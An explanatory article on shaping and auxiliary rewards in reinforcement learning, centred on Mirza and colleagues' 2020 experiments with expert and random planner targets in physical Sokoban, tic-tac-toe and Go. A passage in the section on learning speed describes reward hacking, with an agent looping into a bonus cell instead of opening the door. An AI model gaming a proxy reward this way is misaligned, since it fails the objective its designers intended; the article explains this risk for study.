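# Do auxiliary rewards from expert or random planners help or mislead reinforcement-learning agents?

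## What is a shaping reward, and how can it differ from the true objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent earns for results chosen by the task's designers, such as winning a board game or putting an object in the right box. These rewards often come late and rarely, so designers commonly add others during training. Any added reward is called an auxiliary reward, and a shaping reward is one intended to guide the agent towards the true objective, which is what the designers want it to achieve, as measured by the task's own reward.

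The extra reward can match the true objective closely, loosely or not at all, and a loose match is not always worse. In *Physically Embedded Planning Problems*, Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for reaching intermediate steps proposed by a planning program. They found that random steps helped more than an expert's in one game, but in another the agent stopped improving before it played well.

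### A corridor, a key and a door

A small game can illustrate the basic terms. It is a simplified version of the key-to-door task, which researchers often use to test learning methods. Seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, form a row. The agent starts in cell 3, with a key in cell 0 and a locked door in cell 6. It picks up the key by entering cell 0. Entering cell 6 with the key ends the game and gives the agent a reward of 1, which is the only reward in the game.

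The state is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the agent's cell and whether it holds the key. The actions are stepping left and stepping right, and stepping into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The rule can be fixed or probabilistic, such as stepping left with probability 0.7 when in cell 2 without the key. The best policy is to go left until the agent has the key and then go right, which takes nine moves.

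The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the nine-move route is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, at the start of the game. A route two moves longer is worth about 0.35, so discounting favours short routes. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar corridor at the two extremes. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction anywhere else. At γ = 1, every action in every cell is worth exactly 1 because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so it again has no basis for choosing between them.

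A value function estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect from a given state. Under the best policy with γ = 0.9, the value is 0.43 at the start, 0.59 at cell 0 when the agent has just picked up the key, and 1 at cell 5 when the agent has the key.

Many agents learn by a policy gradient. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ turns the agent's observations into action probabilities. The agent plays an episode, one run of the game, and training then shifts θ so that actions with a high return after them become more probable. In the simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, the shift is

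θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ|sₖ)

Here π(aₖ|sₖ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action at step k, ∇ log π is the direction to move θ to raise that probability, Gₖ is the return from step k onwards, and η is a small step size. Actor-critic methods also learn a value function (the critic), and make the policy (the actor) more likely to choose an action only if it turned out better than the critic predicted.

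### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

The corridor has a sparse reward, one that arrives rarely, often only when the agent completes the task. *What, not how* (2020), a paper on robot learning, points out that sparse rewards are easy to define and do not bias the agent towards a poor solution. However, they make learning slow, for two separate reasons.

One is exploration, because the agent has to find success by chance before it can learn from it. If play stops before the agent has opened the door, every Gₖ in the formula is zero, so the update is zero and the policy doesn't change. An agent that chooses each step by coin toss needs 72 moves on average to fetch the key and reach the door, eight times the length of the best route. That is manageable in the corridor, where there are only two actions and the agent can undo any mistake. But in many puzzles a single wrong push makes a solution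 impossible, and a robot needs a long sequence of small motor commands to make one move. Mirza and colleagues write that waiting for rare lucky successes in problems like these "may be theoretically possible, but it is unworkable in practice".

The other cause is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to the success. Suppose the agent's first success takes those 72 moves. The only reward comes at the end, so the two discounts in the formula, γᵏ⁻¹ and the one inside Gₖ, have the same product at every step. All 72 actions, useful or wasted, therefore get the same weight, 0.9⁷¹, which is less than 0.001. The agent learns to favor the useful actions only over many episodes, because short successes get more weight than long ones.

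The same difficulty arises when an agent learns a value function. A common method, temporal-difference learning, moves the value of each state a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If all values start at zero, the first success raises only the value of cell 5 with the key. A second success, by the direct route, also raises the value of cell 4. If the agent always takes the direct route, the value of the start stays at zero until the ninth success.

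*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the key-to-door task to distinguish exploration from credit assignment. Exploration has to produce the first success and keep producing more, while credit assignment turns that experience into a better policy. In practice, the two problems are hard to tell apart. The survey cites several studies in which standard algorithms struggled to learn from a few isolated successes, and others in which learning improved greatly when training replayed the successes more often. How many successes a method needs before it starts to converge on a good policy is an open question.

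The survey also distinguishes sparse rewards from delayed ones, which the literature often confuses. Rewards are sparse when most actions make no difference to the outcome, and delayed when actions show their effect late, though they may matter all the time. The corridor has elements of both. Many methods give more credit to actions closer in time to the reward. In the corridor, this favours the last steps to the door over the earlier trip to the key, even though those steps would have earned nothing without that trip.

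A shaping reward can ease both problems. Training replaces the task's reward r with r′ = r + F, where F is the shaping term. Suppose F adds 0.1 when the agent picks up the key. The coin-tossing agent now gets its first reward after 30 moves on average instead of 72. The shortest path from the start to a reward is three steps instead of nine, so credit has to be passed back through fewer steps.

### Planners and their targets

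Designers still have to choose what earns the extra reward, and they can leave that choice to a planner. In a physical version of the corridor, the agent is a wheeled robot that sees through a camera and sends commands to its motors many times a second. An abstract state is a simplified description of the situation, such as the cell number and whether the robot has the key, that leaves out wheels, friction and pixels. The planner is a program that takes the current abstract state and returns the one the agent should reach next, called the target. If the robot reaches the target in time, it gets a bonus. It must learn for itself how to drive there.

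A target can lie on a good route to the true objective. At the start of the corridor game, the good target is cell 2, one step nearer the key. An expert planner is a program that solves the abstract game and proposes the next state on its solution, so it always proposes cell 2 here.

A target can also be unrelated to the objective. A random planner picks a valid next state at random, regardless of the key or the door. Its targets can still match the expert's by chance, as half of them do in the inner cells of the corridor. Far fewer would match in Go, where a player may have dozens of legal moves, and Mirza and colleagues acknowledge that random targets "sometimes conflict with the goals of the underlying game".

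Finally, a target can lead away from the objective. A planner that wrongly places the key in cell 5 sends the robot to the right from the start, and a robot that follows it never finds the key. Unlike a random planner's mistakes, this planner's mistakes all point the same way, so the robot does worse as it gets better at following them.

Whether a shaping reward helps depends on how its target relates to the real task. A planner may solve an abstract version of the task perfectly and still misdirect the agent if that version omits something important, such as a puddle where the wheels spin.

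### Where the guidance enters training

The simplest way to use extra guidance is to add a bonus F to the task reward r, giving r′ = r + F. The agent then maximises the total, in which a point from the bonus counts as much as a point from the task. If the bonus is large enough, or the agent can collect it often enough, it can outweigh the true objective.

Training can also keep the extra reward separate and give it its own value function. Mirza and colleagues did this after early agents with one combined value estimate struggled to learn. Both rewards update the same policy in their design, so a bad extra reward can still lead the policy away from the true objective.

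*Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) separates the auxiliary rewards from the main reward more fully. Its method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control, gives each auxiliary task its own policy and learns when to run each one so that the agent explores efficiently. *What, not how* formally defines the auxiliary tasks as sharing the main task's states, actions and physics and differing from it only in their reward functions. The main policy learns from experience that the other policies gather, but only the main task's reward determines what counts as success for it, so the auxiliary rewards mostly affect which experience the agent collects.

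Guidance can also come from a prediction task, without any extra reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained an agent's network to predict, from three recent frames of a game, whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. They picked the examples so that half ended in a reward, however rare rewards were in play. This skew would bias a value function, but the prediction is used only to train the network's features, the internal patterns by which it recognises what is on the screen. The policy uses the same features, so it can learn faster.

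Their full agent reached 87% of expert human performance on a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, against 54% for the same kind of agent without the additions, and learned about ten times faster on average. These figures do not isolate the effect of reward prediction, because the agent also replayed past experience to train its value function and learned separate policies for changing the pixels in different parts of the image. Those policies are another case of a separate reward stream. The agent never acted on them, and they too served only to improve the shared features.

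Prediction tasks can help for reasons beyond the information they contain. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recounts a navigation study in which agents that had to predict depth did significantly better than agents that received a depth map as an extra input. A prediction task does not change what counts as success, but it can still hurt because it competes with the main task for the same network. Roy lists methods for detecting auxiliary tasks that have started to hurt and reducing their weight.

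### Faster learning and different behaviour

An extra reward signal can affect both how quickly an agent learns and what it ends up doing. In a thesis, Roy requires that a reward function let the agent learn efficiently and lead it to the behaviour its designers intended. According to Roy, these two requirements often conflict.

In the corridor, suppose the designer gives the key bonus every time the agent steps into cell 0, even after the key is gone. An agent holding the key can then step out and back in forever. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1, doing this is worth about 0.47 and walking to the door is worth 0.59, so the best policy doesn't change. With a bonus of 0.2, stepping in and out is worth about 0.95, and the best policy never opens the door. Murphy gives a similar example from football, where an agent with a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead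 of trying to win. This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that fails the true objective. It is a risk with any proxy, a measurable signal that training uses in place of, or alongside, the true objective. One family of bonuses, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

Even then, the agent may not learn a best policy in the time it has. With the harmless-looking bonus of 0.1, an agent that has found the bonus but not yet the door will learn to hover around cell 0, so it seldom travels the six cells to the right needed to find the door. Conversely, in a game with rewards so sparse that an unaided agent never succeeds, a bonus that slightly distorts the best policy may still leave the agent far better at the task than it would be without the bonus.

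To answer either question, experimenters have to score the agent only on the task's own reward, without the bonuses, because an agent can raise its total by repeatedly moving in and out of cell 0 without opening any doors. The speed of learning is how fast that score rises. Experimenters have to measure the level where it settles separately, because an agent can improve quickly at first and then stop well short of what a slower learner eventually reaches.

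## How was an agent trained on a planner's targets and the game's reward together?

Mirza and colleagues set out to build a hard benchmark. They took three games that programs already play well in symbolic form, placed them in a physics simulator, and made the agent play each one through a simulated body. Standard agents struggled with even the simplest versions, so the researchers tried to help them with targets from a planner.

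### The three games

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a marked pad. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. In the physical version, the agent is a ball that rolls through a three-dimensional maze and pushes the boxes. It receives images from its own camera and from one above the maze, along with readings of touch, position and movement. The easiest mazes are 5×5 cells with one box, and the hardest are 10×10 with four. A game lasts at most 45 seconds, or 900 steps.

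On an open floor, the ball can push a box diagonally or work it loose from a wall, which the symbolic game of Sokoban forbids. A second variant therefore has small pegs at the grid points to keep the boxes moving in straight lines. The pegs also make pushing harder, because a badly aligned box gets stuck on them, and they don't fully enforce the rules. In *Beyond Tabula-Rasa*, Karkus, Mirza and colleagues (2020) trained a similar agent on the version with pegs, and it learned to free boxes from walls and to push several at once.

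The agent gets 10 points for solving the puzzle, 1 point for each box it pushes onto a pad, and −1 for each box it pushes off. The last two are shaping rewards, so the game's own reward already gives the agent some guidance. Apart from the effect of discounting, the agent gains nothing by repeatedly pushing a box on and off a pad, because the two rewards cancel out. Shaping rewards can still mislead the agent, because it earns a point for pushing a box onto the nearest pad even if that box then blocks the way for the others.

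This built-in guidance matters a great deal because Mirza and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for the task's reward. The 10 points for solving a puzzle are worth only 1.3 when they are 10 seconds away, and about 0.001 at 45 seconds. Early in a long game, the points for single boxes are almost all that the agent can learn from.

The other two games are tic-tac-toe and Go on a 7×7 board. In both, the agent plays against a programmed opponent, controlling a robot arm that touches the board to make a move. The reward depends on the result of the game, so it arrives only at the end. To earn it, the agent has to choose good moves and carry them out with a series of accurate arm movements.

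### One auxiliary episode

Training divides each game into short auxiliary episodes, one for each target. In Sokoban, an episode begins when the planner reads the abstract state, a grid that marks the walls, pads, boxes and ball. It returns a neighbouring state as the target, for example the same grid with the ball one cell further right and a box pushed ahead of it. The agent receives this target as an extra input and has 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, to reach it. It earns a constant reward if it succeeds and nothing if time runs out. In either case, the planner then sets a new target and the game continues, so one game can contain dozens of auxiliary episodes.

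The target is so close that the agent can earn its first reward with a few lucky moves. It loses no reward when it leaves the target state, so this is not potential-based shaping.

In Sokoban, the expert planner was a neural network of the type that Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained on the symbolic game in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its layers have memory and process the board several times before each move, but it has no built-in search or model of the rules. It learned by reinforcement learning alone. After a billion training steps, the best version solved 99% of new four-box puzzles. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents of this type behave as if they plan internally. In tic-tac-toe and Go, the expert was also a program that plays the symbolic game well.

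The Sokoban network treats every push as moving a box exactly one cell, but the ball may leave a box askew against a peg. A target can therefore be right for the puzzle but very hard for the ball to reach.

In Karkus and colleagues' version of the random-planner agent, the agent earned 0.1 points for reaching one of the four neighbouring states within 50 steps. Updates from this reward had half the weight of updates from the game's reward. If the agent reached a target every 20 steps for 900 steps, it would collect 45 target rewards, worth 2.25 points after weighting and before discounting. At that rate, the targets would outweigh a single box but not a solved four-box puzzle, which is worth 14 points.

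### Two value estimates for one policy

A single network controls the agent. Karkus and colleagues describe one part that processes images and another that processes readings from the body's sensors, both feeding into a component with memory. The network then outputs the action probabilities and two value estimates, V for the game's reward and W for the target reward.

Both rewards train the policy by the same rule, which comes from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*. In their notation, with the target reward added, the two updates at step t are

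game: ρₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|xₜ) · [rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − V(xₜ)]

target: ρₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|xₜ) · [uₜ + βwₜ₊₁ − W(xₜ)]

Here xₜ is what the agent observes, including the target, and aₜ is its action. The game's reward rₜ has discount factor γ = 0.99. The target reward uₜ is a constant c when the agent reaches the target and zero otherwise, with discount factor β = 0.9 or 0.98. The terms vₜ₊₁ and wₜ₊₁ estimate the value of the next state from the rewards that followed. Each bracket therefore measures how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted.

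The factor ρₜ corrects for the delay between playing a game and learning from it. Many copies of the agent play at once and send their games to a central program that updates the network, so the policy has usually changed a little by the time the program uses a game. The factor is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, capped so that no single action can cause a huge update.

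Training adds the two updates together, so it can make an action more probable even though it hurts the agent's chances in the game. Separate value estimates don't prevent this. Suppose an action leaves the agent 0.1 points worse off in the game than V predicted, but brings it closer to a target, beating W's prediction by 0.3. The sum is +0.2, so the action becomes more probable.

Separate estimates make the values easier to learn. The early agents struggled with a single estimate, which has to predict a slow, rare reward and a quick, frequent one as one number. It also has to account for later targets that the planner has not yet chosen, which it can't do if the planner picks them at random. W is easier to learn because it covers only the current target and stops when the auxiliary episode ends.

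Estimating the value of each reward separately is not always better, however. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) combined a game's reward with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They pointed out that a return is a sum of rewards, so a program can estimate each reward's value separately and add the results, which lets each reward have its own discount factor and its own rule for when an episode ends. But when both rewards had the same episodes and the same discount factor, a single estimate did slightly better than two. In the planner experiment, the two rewards differ in both their episodes and their discount factors.

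Recent work on robots also uses separate value estimates for different rewards. For walking robots that navigate to a goal, *GUIDE* (2026) uses one estimate for the sparse task reward and another for the dense shaping reward. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses three, for walking, arm movement and footstep timing. It rescales the results from each to a common range before adding them, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger. In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared a shared value output with separate outputs for three rewards, and the separate outputs did better on all three.

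*GDPO* (2026) argues that, in language models, adding rewards together before rescaling them can lose information even without a critic. A common method adds up each answer's rewards, then rescales the totals within a group of answers. Suppose a group has two answers, and the second beats the first by one point on one reward. The rescaled scores are −1 and +1, the same as if the second answer had won by a point on each of two rewards. Rescaling each reward before adding would give −2 and +2 when the second answer wins on both rewards.

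### What the combined update maximises

Roughly, the agent learns to maximise the sum of two discounted totals:

J(θ) ≈ E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] + E[Σⱼ cβ^dⱼ]

The first total is the discounted reward from the game. The second adds a term for each target j that the planner sets during the game, where dⱼ is the delay before the agent reaches that target. A target the agent misses adds nothing. E is the average over many games. The constant c sets the weight of the targets relative to the game's reward, so doubling c doubles that weight.

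The discount factor β decides how far ahead the agent looks for a target. This is what a target reward of 1 is worth after different delays, with the game's discount factor for comparison:

| Delay | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.98 | Discount 0.99 (game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (1 second) | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 50 steps (2.5 seconds) | 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for reaching a target only at the end of the agent's 50 steps counts for almost nothing when the planner sets that target. The agent therefore learns mainly about the last half-second or so of each movement, and it has a strong incentive to hurry. With a discount factor of 0.98, it can learn from the whole attempt.

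The formula is approximate for two reasons. The first is that W stops at the end of each auxiliary episode, so the target reward gives the agent no credit for finishing in a good position for the next target. This cutoff also helps by leaving the agent little reason to prolong the game. Suppose that an agent reaches a target every 20 steps. With a single value estimate and a discount factor of 0.99, it would expect about 4.5c in future target rewards at any moment, and it would lose them all by solving the puzzle and ending the game. With separate auxiliary episodes, it would lose at most the reward for the current target.

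The second reason is that the update rule from Espeholt and colleagues, like most modern algorithms, leaves out the factor γᵏ⁻¹ by which REINFORCE shrinks the updates from later steps. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that without this factor the update need not be the gradient of any function. There may therefore be no single quantity that the agent is steadily increasing.

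They also built an example in which such an agent learns the worst possible policy. One parameter controls the choice in every state, and the discount factor is 0, so the agent learns only from the immediate effect of each choice. Always choosing the first action earns 1, then −2, then 100, while always choosing the second earns −1, then 2, then −100. The first choice favours the first action by 2 points, and the second choice favours the second action by 4. The final reward has no influence because no later choice affects it. On balance, the agent learns to choose the second action and earns a total of −99 instead of 99.

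A discount factor of 0 is the extreme case, and the problem shrinks as the factor approaches 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) compares the usual update with the gradient of the undiscounted reward and shows that the error is at most proportional to 1 minus the discount factor. This difference is 0.01 for the game's reward and 0.1 for targets at a discount of 0.9. The formula for J is therefore a fair guide to what the agent learns, but it can be wrong.

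### How the three agents differed

Mirza and colleagues compared an agent with an expert planner, an agent with a random planner, and a vanilla agent that learned from the game's reward without a planner. Ideally, only the reward for reaching targets would differ between them. In Sokoban, several things did:

| Agent | Abstract state as input | Target as input | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | No | None | Game only |
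| Random planner | Yes | A random valid next state | Game and targets |
| Expert planner | Yes | The next state on the expert's solution | Game and targets |

The vanilla agent has to work out from images where the walls, boxes and pads are, while the other two receive this information as a grid. When Karkus and colleagues reprinted the results, they labelled the three agents by these extra inputs instead of by planner. Any advantage over the vanilla agent could come from the grid, the planner's targets or both. The grid could matter a lot. In early experiments by Karkus and colleagues, a standard network with memory failed to learn to reconstruct the grid from the ball's camera, even when it was trained on the correct answers, though the agents here had an easier view, from above. The later version by Karkus and colleagues does not separate the two effects, because it also added the grid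 and the targets together.

The expert and random agents make a cleaner comparison, since both see the grid and both are rewarded for reaching targets. But the expert's target also hints at the best next move, and the agent can use that hint whether or not it is rewarded for following it. Mirza and colleagues measured success over the last 5,000 episodes of training, when the agent was still receiving hints. A high score with the expert planner therefore shows that the agent can carry out a good plan, but not whether it could find one by itself. An agent that saw the expert's targets but got no reward for reaching them would have shown how much the reward contributed.

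Comparisons between games are weaker still, because Mirza and colleagues tuned the size of the rewards separately for each task. The targets may have had more weight relative to the game's reward in one game than in another. If random targets help in Sokoban and hurt elsewhere, the cause could be the game or the tuning.

They also trained each agent with only a few random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run. The choice of seeds can change the results a lot. Burda and colleagues averaged five runs of their best settings on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, then repeated the test with ten new seeds and got very different results. Changes to their code may have caused part of the difference, but they attributed most of it to chance, such as whether an agent happened to go left or right out of the first room.

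## Did the expert's and the random planner's targets help?

Expert targets helped in all three games, while random targets had mixed effects. Mirza and colleagues found that both kinds greatly raised the success rate on the hardest Sokoban puzzles, but random targets lowered it on easier puzzles with pegs. Random targets gave only an early boost in tic-tac-toe and no benefit in Go.

### Sokoban

The Sokoban agents trained for 15 billion steps, which at 20 steps a second is about 24 years of play. They practised on a mix of five levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, a 10×10 maze with four boxes, they solved these shares of the puzzles:

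| Hardest level | Vanilla | Random planner | Expert planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pegs | 62.9% | 97.7% | 95.0% |
| With pegs | 9.4% | 30.2% | 54.6% |

Without pegs, the vanilla agent failed more than a third of the puzzles. The agent with the expert planner failed one in 20, and the agent with the random planner failed about one in 43. Pegs made the puzzles much harder for all three agents, but the agent with the expert planner still succeeded almost six times as often as the vanilla agent, and the agent with the random planner about three times as often.

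These figures give an agent no credit for placing three boxes out of four, so modest differences in skill can produce large differences in the score. If an agent had the same chance of placing each box, independently of the others, it would need a 55% chance per box to solve 9.4% of the puzzles, 74% to solve 30.2%, and 86% to solve 54.6%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because in practice the boxes get in each other's way.

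The random planner led by 2.7 points without pegs, but the expert led by 24 points with them. The random planner's lead is probably not due to getting easier puzzles by chance. If the 5,000 final episodes were spread evenly over the five levels, each agent's score would be based on about 1,000 puzzles, and the difference would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. But Mirza and colleagues trained as few as two copies of each agent, and another pair of training runs could easily differ by more than 2.7 points. It is therefore safer to conclude that the two planners did about equally well without pegs. The expert's lead with pegs is harder to attribute to chance.

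Physical shortcuts may explain why the expert's advantage depends on the pegs. An open floor allows diagonal pushes and rescues from walls, which the symbolic game forbids. Because the expert plans for the symbolic game, its targets can lead the agent along a longer route than necessary. A poor push also does less harm if the ball can undo it, so good targets help less. Pegs make the physical game more like the symbolic one, so pushing in the right order matters more.

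### Harm on the easier levels

Random targets raised success on the two harder levels with pegs but lowered it on the three easier ones. Mirza and colleagues do not discuss this loss in their text. On the easiest level, a 5×5 maze with one box, the vanilla agent solved 99.8% of the puzzles, while the agent with the random planner solved 75.2%.

The vanilla agent already scored close to the maximum on this level, so extra guidance could do little to raise its score. That explains why random targets did not help there, but not why they caused so many failures.

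Random targets may have led the agent to make pushes it could not undo. In the symbolic game, the player cannot pull boxes and would have to stand inside an outer wall to push a box away from it. A box that touches an outer wall therefore stays against it, and the puzzle is lost unless there is a pad along the same wall.

Small mazes have proportionally more of these dangerous cells. In an empty 5×5 room, 16 of the 25 cells lie along a wall, compared with 36 of the 100 cells in a 10×10 room. The ball also spends more time near a box in a small room. When it is next to a box with free floor beyond, pushing the box is one of at most four possible moves, so a random planner proposes that push at least a quarter of the time, whether or not it makes the puzzle unsolvable.

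No experiment has tested this hypothesis. One reason to doubt it is that pegs do not make every bad push permanent, since the agent that Karkus and colleagues trained could still free boxes from walls.

Second, a well-trained agent should have little reason to ruin an easy puzzle to reach a target. Solving a one-box puzzle earns 11 points, discounted to about 1.5 when the solution is 10 seconds away. In Karkus and colleagues' settings, reaching a target is worth 0.05, which would outweigh solving the puzzle only if the solution were more than about 27 seconds away. For the hypothesis to hold, the targets in the first study must have been worth much more, or the agent must have failed to learn which pushes make a puzzle unsolvable.

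The agent may instead have wasted time on detours to random targets, each of which can use up 2.5 of the game's 45 seconds. It trained on all five levels with a single network, so it may also have carried over a habit of following targets from harder levels. That habit could help with puzzles the agent can't otherwise solve, but hurt its performance on those it can solve without targets.

Experimenters could test these explanations by checking how the failed games ended. A box stuck against the wrong wall would suggest a fatal push, while a board that was still solvable would suggest wasted time. They could also train an agent with a planner that chooses randomly among only the moves that leave the puzzle solvable. If the harm disappeared, fatal pushes would be the likely cause.

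The 75.2% may understate what the agent had learned about Sokoban, so it would also help to know how well the agent plays without random targets.

### Tic-tac-toe and Go

In tic-tac-toe, the expert's targets cut the number of games the agent needed to about a fifth. Random targets also helped early in training, but the agent then stopped improving.

This pattern makes sense because any target gives the robot arm practice while it still can't reliably touch the square it is aiming for. Once it can, its results depend on choosing the right square, and random targets don't help it learn that.

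Suppose the agent moves first and its opponent has two marks in a row after four moves. Five squares are empty, and only one of them blocks the opponent's win. A random planner picks that square one time in five. If the agent has to block again on its next turn, with three squares left, the planner picks the blocking square one time in three. An agent that always followed the targets would survive both threats once in 15 games.

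A bad target usually does less harm in Sokoban than in tic-tac-toe. Most of the ball's moves in Sokoban don't push anything, so a random target often causes no more than a short detour. In tic-tac-toe, every target is a permanent move that the opponent can reply to. An agent can ignore a bad target, but then it doesn't get the bonus.

Go was much harder. Only the agent with the expert planner learned to play, and after about 4 million games it was winning about 60% of the time. The agent with the random planner made no progress, and the vanilla agent won about one game in 1,000.

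At that rate, a vanilla agent would win only about 4,000 of 4 million games. The agent with the expert's targets received a reward after each correct move, even in games it lost.

The random planner also rewards single moves, but it rarely picks a good one. A 7×7 board has 49 points, so at the start the planner proposes any particular point about 2% of the time. Practice at touching the board was apparently not enough to make the agent win more often, though it did lead to some early progress in tic-tac-toe.

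The agent saw the expert's next move throughout, so its 60% win rate does not show that it understood Go. Its losses could have come from inaccurate touches, ignoring good advice, or the expert's own mistakes, and the win rate alone can't separate these causes.

### A second test of random targets

Karkus and colleagues ran a near-replication of the Sokoban result with pegs. To get a strong baseline for their own modular agent, they trained a single network with the abstract state and random targets as extra inputs, a method they called structured RL. It solved 77.0% of the hard levels, while an agent without the targets or the abstract state solved 27.9%. Both agents saw the maze from above.

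Both success rates are far higher than in the first study, but the conditions differed:

| | Mirza and colleagues | Karkus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success with random targets and abstract state | 30.2% | 77.0% |
| Success with neither | 9.4% | 27.9% |
| Time limit for a game | 45 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Reward for reaching a target | Tuned separately for each game | 0.1, with half weight in the updates |
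| Length of training | 15 billion steps | Up to 21 days |

Karkus and colleagues warn that the results of the two studies are not directly comparable. The clearest reason is that the second time limit is longer. An agent that needs a minute to solve a puzzle fails under the first limit but succeeds under the second. The longer limit also gives an agent more chances to find a solution by chance during training, and more time to recover after following a bad target.

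The time limit also changes how much the agent can earn from targets. If the agent reaches one every 20 steps for the full 240 seconds, it collects 240 target rewards. With the half weighting, these are worth 12 points before discounting, almost as much as the 14 points for solving a four-box puzzle. Under the 45-second limit, the same settings would give it 2.25 points. A longer game can therefore make the puzzle easier to finish but also make the targets more distracting.

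Comparing agents within each study avoids these problems. In both studies, the agent with random targets solved about three times as many hard puzzles as the agent without them. This supports the first study's finding that combining abstract state with random targets helps on hard levels with pegs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the targets rather than the abstract state, or whether random targets harm agents on easy levels.

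Random targets follow the symbolic rules, but this agent still learned physical shortcuts outside those rules, such as pushing several boxes at once. Some of its successes may therefore have come from situations that a symbolic planner would treat as unsolvable.

### Later work on physical games

There appears to be no published rerun of the three original tasks, so the 2020 figures describe agents of that time. Researchers still use Sokoban, but often in two-dimensional form. *Looped Actor* (2026) tests networks that can repeat part of their computation before choosing an action, and it uses a 10×10 symbolic version of the game. This version tests planning without requiring the agent to control a body.

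*Embodied Playground* (2026) also studies agents with bodies, using 410 simulated robot tasks that combine physical, strategic and spatial reasoning. It tests whether agents built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, can keep a long task on track when early actions limit what is possible later. The 2020 experiment instead compared ways of training an agent from scratch.

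*Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning* (Achterhold, Krimmel and Stueckler, 2022) is the closest follow-up. It also uses physical board games, but chooses two simpler ones with no opponent. In LightsOut, pressing a field on a 5×5 board switches that field and its direct neighbours on or off, and the aim is to turn every light off. In TileSwap, the player sorts nine numbered chips by swapping neighbours. The agent controlled either a cursor, a two-jointed arm or a simulated Jaco robot arm.

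Their agent, SEADS, first practises moves and only later plans with them. During training, it picks one of K numbered skills at random and tries to carry it out. It also learns a model, q, that predicts how each skill will change the board. In its basic form, the reward for skill k is

R = log [q(z′|z, k) / Σⱼ q(z′|z, j)] + log K

Here z is the board before the attempt, z′ is the board afterwards, and the sum runs over all K skills. The reward is high when the change on the board reveals which skill the agent used. With 25 skills, it reaches its maximum of about 3.2 when only skill k could have produced the change, and it is zero when every skill was equally likely to produce it. If the board does not change, the agent gets about −6.4. The full method adds a bonus for changes that the model does not yet predict.

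So the agent learns to make each number stand for a different move, without receiving a reward for winning. To solve a puzzle, it uses its model to search for the shortest sequence of skills that leads to the finished board. It then carries out that sequence, and can replan after each move in case something went wrong.

With the Jaco arm, SEADS solved 94.9% of LightsOut puzzles and 98.8% of TileSwap puzzles after at most 10 million training steps. These puzzles needed no more than five moves. The search took more than five minutes for LightsOut puzzles nine or more moves from the solution. On a real robot arm that tapped a tablet, the agent solved all 25 test boards after about 43.5 hours of practice.

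Achterhold and colleagues compared SEADS with two other agents. One was a standard agent that earned a reward of 1 only when it solved the puzzle. The other had two layers, with the upper layer learning to set target boards for the lower one. With the Jaco arm, neither of these two agents made progress in either game in any of five training runs.

Here, the standard agent received the full state of the board and still learned nothing with the Jaco arm, so knowing the state is not always enough. This bears on a weakness of the 2020 comparison, which gave the abstract state only to the agents with planners. But the games and training conditions were different, and the standard agent here had no equivalent of Sokoban's points for single boxes, so the abstract state may still have helped a lot in Sokoban.

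SEADS shows that practising random moves can be useful when a planner chooses the moves during the game itself. It can't show whether irreversible pushes caused the harm in Sokoban, because every move in its two games is reversible. Pressing a LightsOut field twice or swapping the same two chips twice restores the board.

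## Why can random targets help at all?

In both Sokoban studies, agents with random targets solved about three times as many hard puzzles with pegs as agents without such targets, even though a random target carries no information about how to solve a puzzle. The abstract state that these agents also received may explain part of the gain. The targets themselves could help by making the agent explore more widely, by teaching it to control its body, or by improving the features that its network learns. Random targets also do less damage than a wrong expert, because they don't keep pushing the agent in the same direction.

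### Exploring in larger steps

An untrained policy chooses motor commands almost at random, so most of its movements cancel out. Suppose the agent moves one unit per step, and the direction of each step is independent of the others. After T steps x₁ to x_T, its average squared distance from the start is

E|x₁ + … + x_T|² = Σᵢ E|xᵢ|² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[xᵢ · xⱼ] = T + 0

The second sum is zero because two independent directions are as likely to oppose each other as to agree. The agent therefore typically ends up √T units from where it started. If it keeps each direction for k steps, it makes T/k independent moves of length k. The average squared distance is then (T/k) · k² = kT, and the typical distance is √(kT).

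A 45-second game of Sokoban has 900 steps. An agent that picks a new random direction at every step ends up about 30 units from where it started. If it holds each direction for 25 steps, it ends up about 150 units away.

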